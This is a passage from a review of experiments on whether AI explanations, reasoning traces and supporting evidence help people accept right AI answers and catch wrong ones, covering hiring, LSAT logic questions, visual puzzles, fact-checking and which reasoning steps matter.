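The 752 participants acted as hiring managers. They first studied ten past hiring decisions, which the AI also received. They then judged 20 candidates from scores for education and experience. For another 20, they also had a score for personality fit, which counted for more than either of the others. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this score. For every candidate, participants made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. They earned money for each correct decision.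 One group saw no reasoning, one saw brief reasoning, and one saw extensive reasoning with three lines of argument that reached the same recommendation.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when both had the same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI when they knew more than it did | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from the extra information (percentage points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

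People who saw the AI's reasoning deferred to it more, even when they knew the AI lacked the most important score. They also gained less from having that score. The length of the reasoning made little difference, so shortening it would not solve the problem.

The third row probably overstates the harm. It shows how much accuracy rose from the first 20 cases to the second 20, and Chen and colleagues note that the reasoning modestly improved decisions in the first 20. Someone who rises from 70% to 88% gains 18 points, while someone who rises from 72% to 88% gains only 16 but ends up equally accurate. Part of the smaller gain may therefore reflect a better start. The second row is limited because it combines agreement with right and wrong recommendations.

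The experiment casts some doubt on having people decide before they see the advice, a remedy also seen in ONCOCIN and the apartment experiments, because these participants decided first and the reasoning still moved them toward the AI's advice.

### Logic problems and visual puzzles

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that show the clearest benefit. One gave 80 university students ten multiple-choice logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI was right on six and wrong on four. The students were split into four groups of 20. One group saw only the AI's answer, and the other three also saw either a short explanation by the AI, an explanation by a human expert, or the probability that the AI gave to each option.

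| Shown with the AI's answer | AI right: participant accepted | AI wrong: participant found the right answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The AI's explanation raised participants' share of correct answers by 24 points. Sixteen of those points came from accepting more of the AI's right answers (0.6 × 26.7), and eight came from correcting more of its wrong ones (0.4 × 20). Only the group that saw this explanation scored above 60%, which is what participants would have scored by accepting every answer unread.

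The result needs repeating on more questions. Everyone saw the same four wrong answers, so an obvious blunder in one or two of the explanations could have produced much of the improvement in corrections. The paper also prints the same test statistic for overall accuracy and for corrections, probably a copying error, so the strength of the statistical evidence on corrections is unclear. The explanations were also short rationales that the AI wrote for a reader, not the long text that a reasoning model produces while it works.

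The other two experiments used visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In the first, 27 participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then an explanation, either a paragraph of text or a map of the areas that had influenced the AI.

| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
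| Confidence (1–5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The AI's answer raised people's accuracy but not their confidence, and the explanation raised only their confidence. In the second puzzle experiment, with 100 people, nothing shown alongside the AI's answer improved accuracy significantly over the answer alone. People who read a written explanation recovered from 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 37.5% for people who saw probabilities, though this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.055 across the AI groups).

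Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit written problems. A reader can compare an explanation of an LSAT argument directly with the argument. To check an explanation of a visual puzzle, they have to translate the words back into shapes, which may be harder than studying the picture. But the two tasks used different models, so the explanations may also have differed in quality.

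### Evidence beside the explanation

Another way to help people check a model is to give them the material it used. Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested this with 208 people and eight claims from fact-checking websites. A language model judged each claim true or false, and was wrong about half of them. Participants could open two documents the model had used. They then chose whether to use the model's verdict or do more research.

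One group saw only the verdict and the model's certainty as a percentage. A second group also read an explanation of the verdict, and a third read an explanation of why the model was certain or uncertain.

| | No explanation | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
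| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The explanations had no significant effect on how often people used right or wrong verdicts, but they led people to open less of the evidence. People seem to have read the explanations in place of some of the evidence, which could make their decisions worse if an explanation misrepresented a document they never opened.

Participants named the evidence as a basis for 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source. But every participant had access to the evidence, so the experiment cannot show how much it improved their decisions. A fairly high proportion of participants opened the documents, probably because the documents were on the same screen. Warren and colleagues report that people in earlier studies followed only 10% to 28% of the AI's links to outside sources.

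The design also made people pay more attention to the AI than they otherwise might have. In early trials, participants tended to read the evidence and ignore the model, so the researchers set a five-minute limit and asked them whether to use the AI's verdict, rather than whether the claim was true. People who have good evidence and enough time may not need the model's reasoning.

### Whether the text shows which steps mattered

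An overseer with little time would like to read only the steps that determined the answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could identify those steps from the text. The study is only indirect evidence about human readers because none of the judges were people.

They measured a step's importance by its "advantage", which is

the chance of reaching the final answer after the step − the chance before it.

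To estimate the chance that a model would reach the same final answer, researchers stopped it at each point in its reasoning, let it finish 50 times from there, and counted how often it did. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake, in sentences that look equally important on the page. The first, about the problem's setup, left the chance unchanged. The second, about the coordinates of a point, led the model to find a sign error and raised the chance from about 52% to 94%.

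Du and colleagues called a step consequential if it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. In one small model's mathematics answers, fewer than 2% of steps met this threshold. Larger judges were better at finding these steps, but even the best scored about a ninth of the maximum score that measurement noise allowed.

Training the judges for the task helped, mostly when the final answer was wrong. Of the 0.5% of steps that the trained judges ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential when the answer was wrong, but only 8% to 16% when it was right. Wrong answers may be easier because the model often invents them at the end, so a judge can do well by picking the last step.

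People might notice things that these judges missed, but Lim and colleagues' participants agreed little on which step led most directly to the answer, so some of them must have been wrong.

A step can also be logically necessary to the argument and still have zero advantage. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that evaluates a logical expression and would reach the right answer from any point. A step that works out part of the expression does not change the model's chance of success, but a reader who wants to check the argument should still read it. In a derivation trace, the argument is what produced the answer, so the reader does not have to choose between steps that matter to the argument and steps that affected the answer.

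### Why the results differ

Explanations seem to help most when they let readers make a check they could not easily have made alone. The LSAT explanations did this by pointing out what to compare with the passage. In the fact-checking experiment, people could already check the verdict against the documents, so an explanation had less to add. In the hiring experiment, no account of the AI's reasoning could show participants how much weight to give a score that the AI didn't have. This pattern fits Fok and Weld's thesis that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the answer.

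The science problems fit less well, because Palod and colleagues chose them so that participants could not verify the answers, yet R1's reasoning still improved participants' judgments. Participants may have been able to check some of the steps, or they may have taken confusion in the text as a sign that the answer was wrong.

Format alone does not explain the differences. People corrected more wrong answers after reading the LSAT explanations but accepted slightly more wrong answers after reading the one-sided arguments about science problems, although both were written to be read. The raw reasoning that people disliked in Bhambri and colleagues' study led to as many correct judgments on science problems as any other format. Readers' ratings are a better guide to how hard a text is to read than to how well it will help them judge an answer.

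These experiments used different models, tasks and participants, so comparisons between them are indirect. A direct test would show people the same explanations with and without the material needed to check them, and count how many right and wrong answers they accepted in each case.

The share of wrong answers was also unusually high, at 40% to 50% in the experiments on logic questions, science problems and fact-checking. Participants in the logic and science experiments also earned money for catching errors. When errors are rarer, people have less to gain from checking, as Vasconcelos and colleagues' account implies, and get less practice at recognizing a bad argument.
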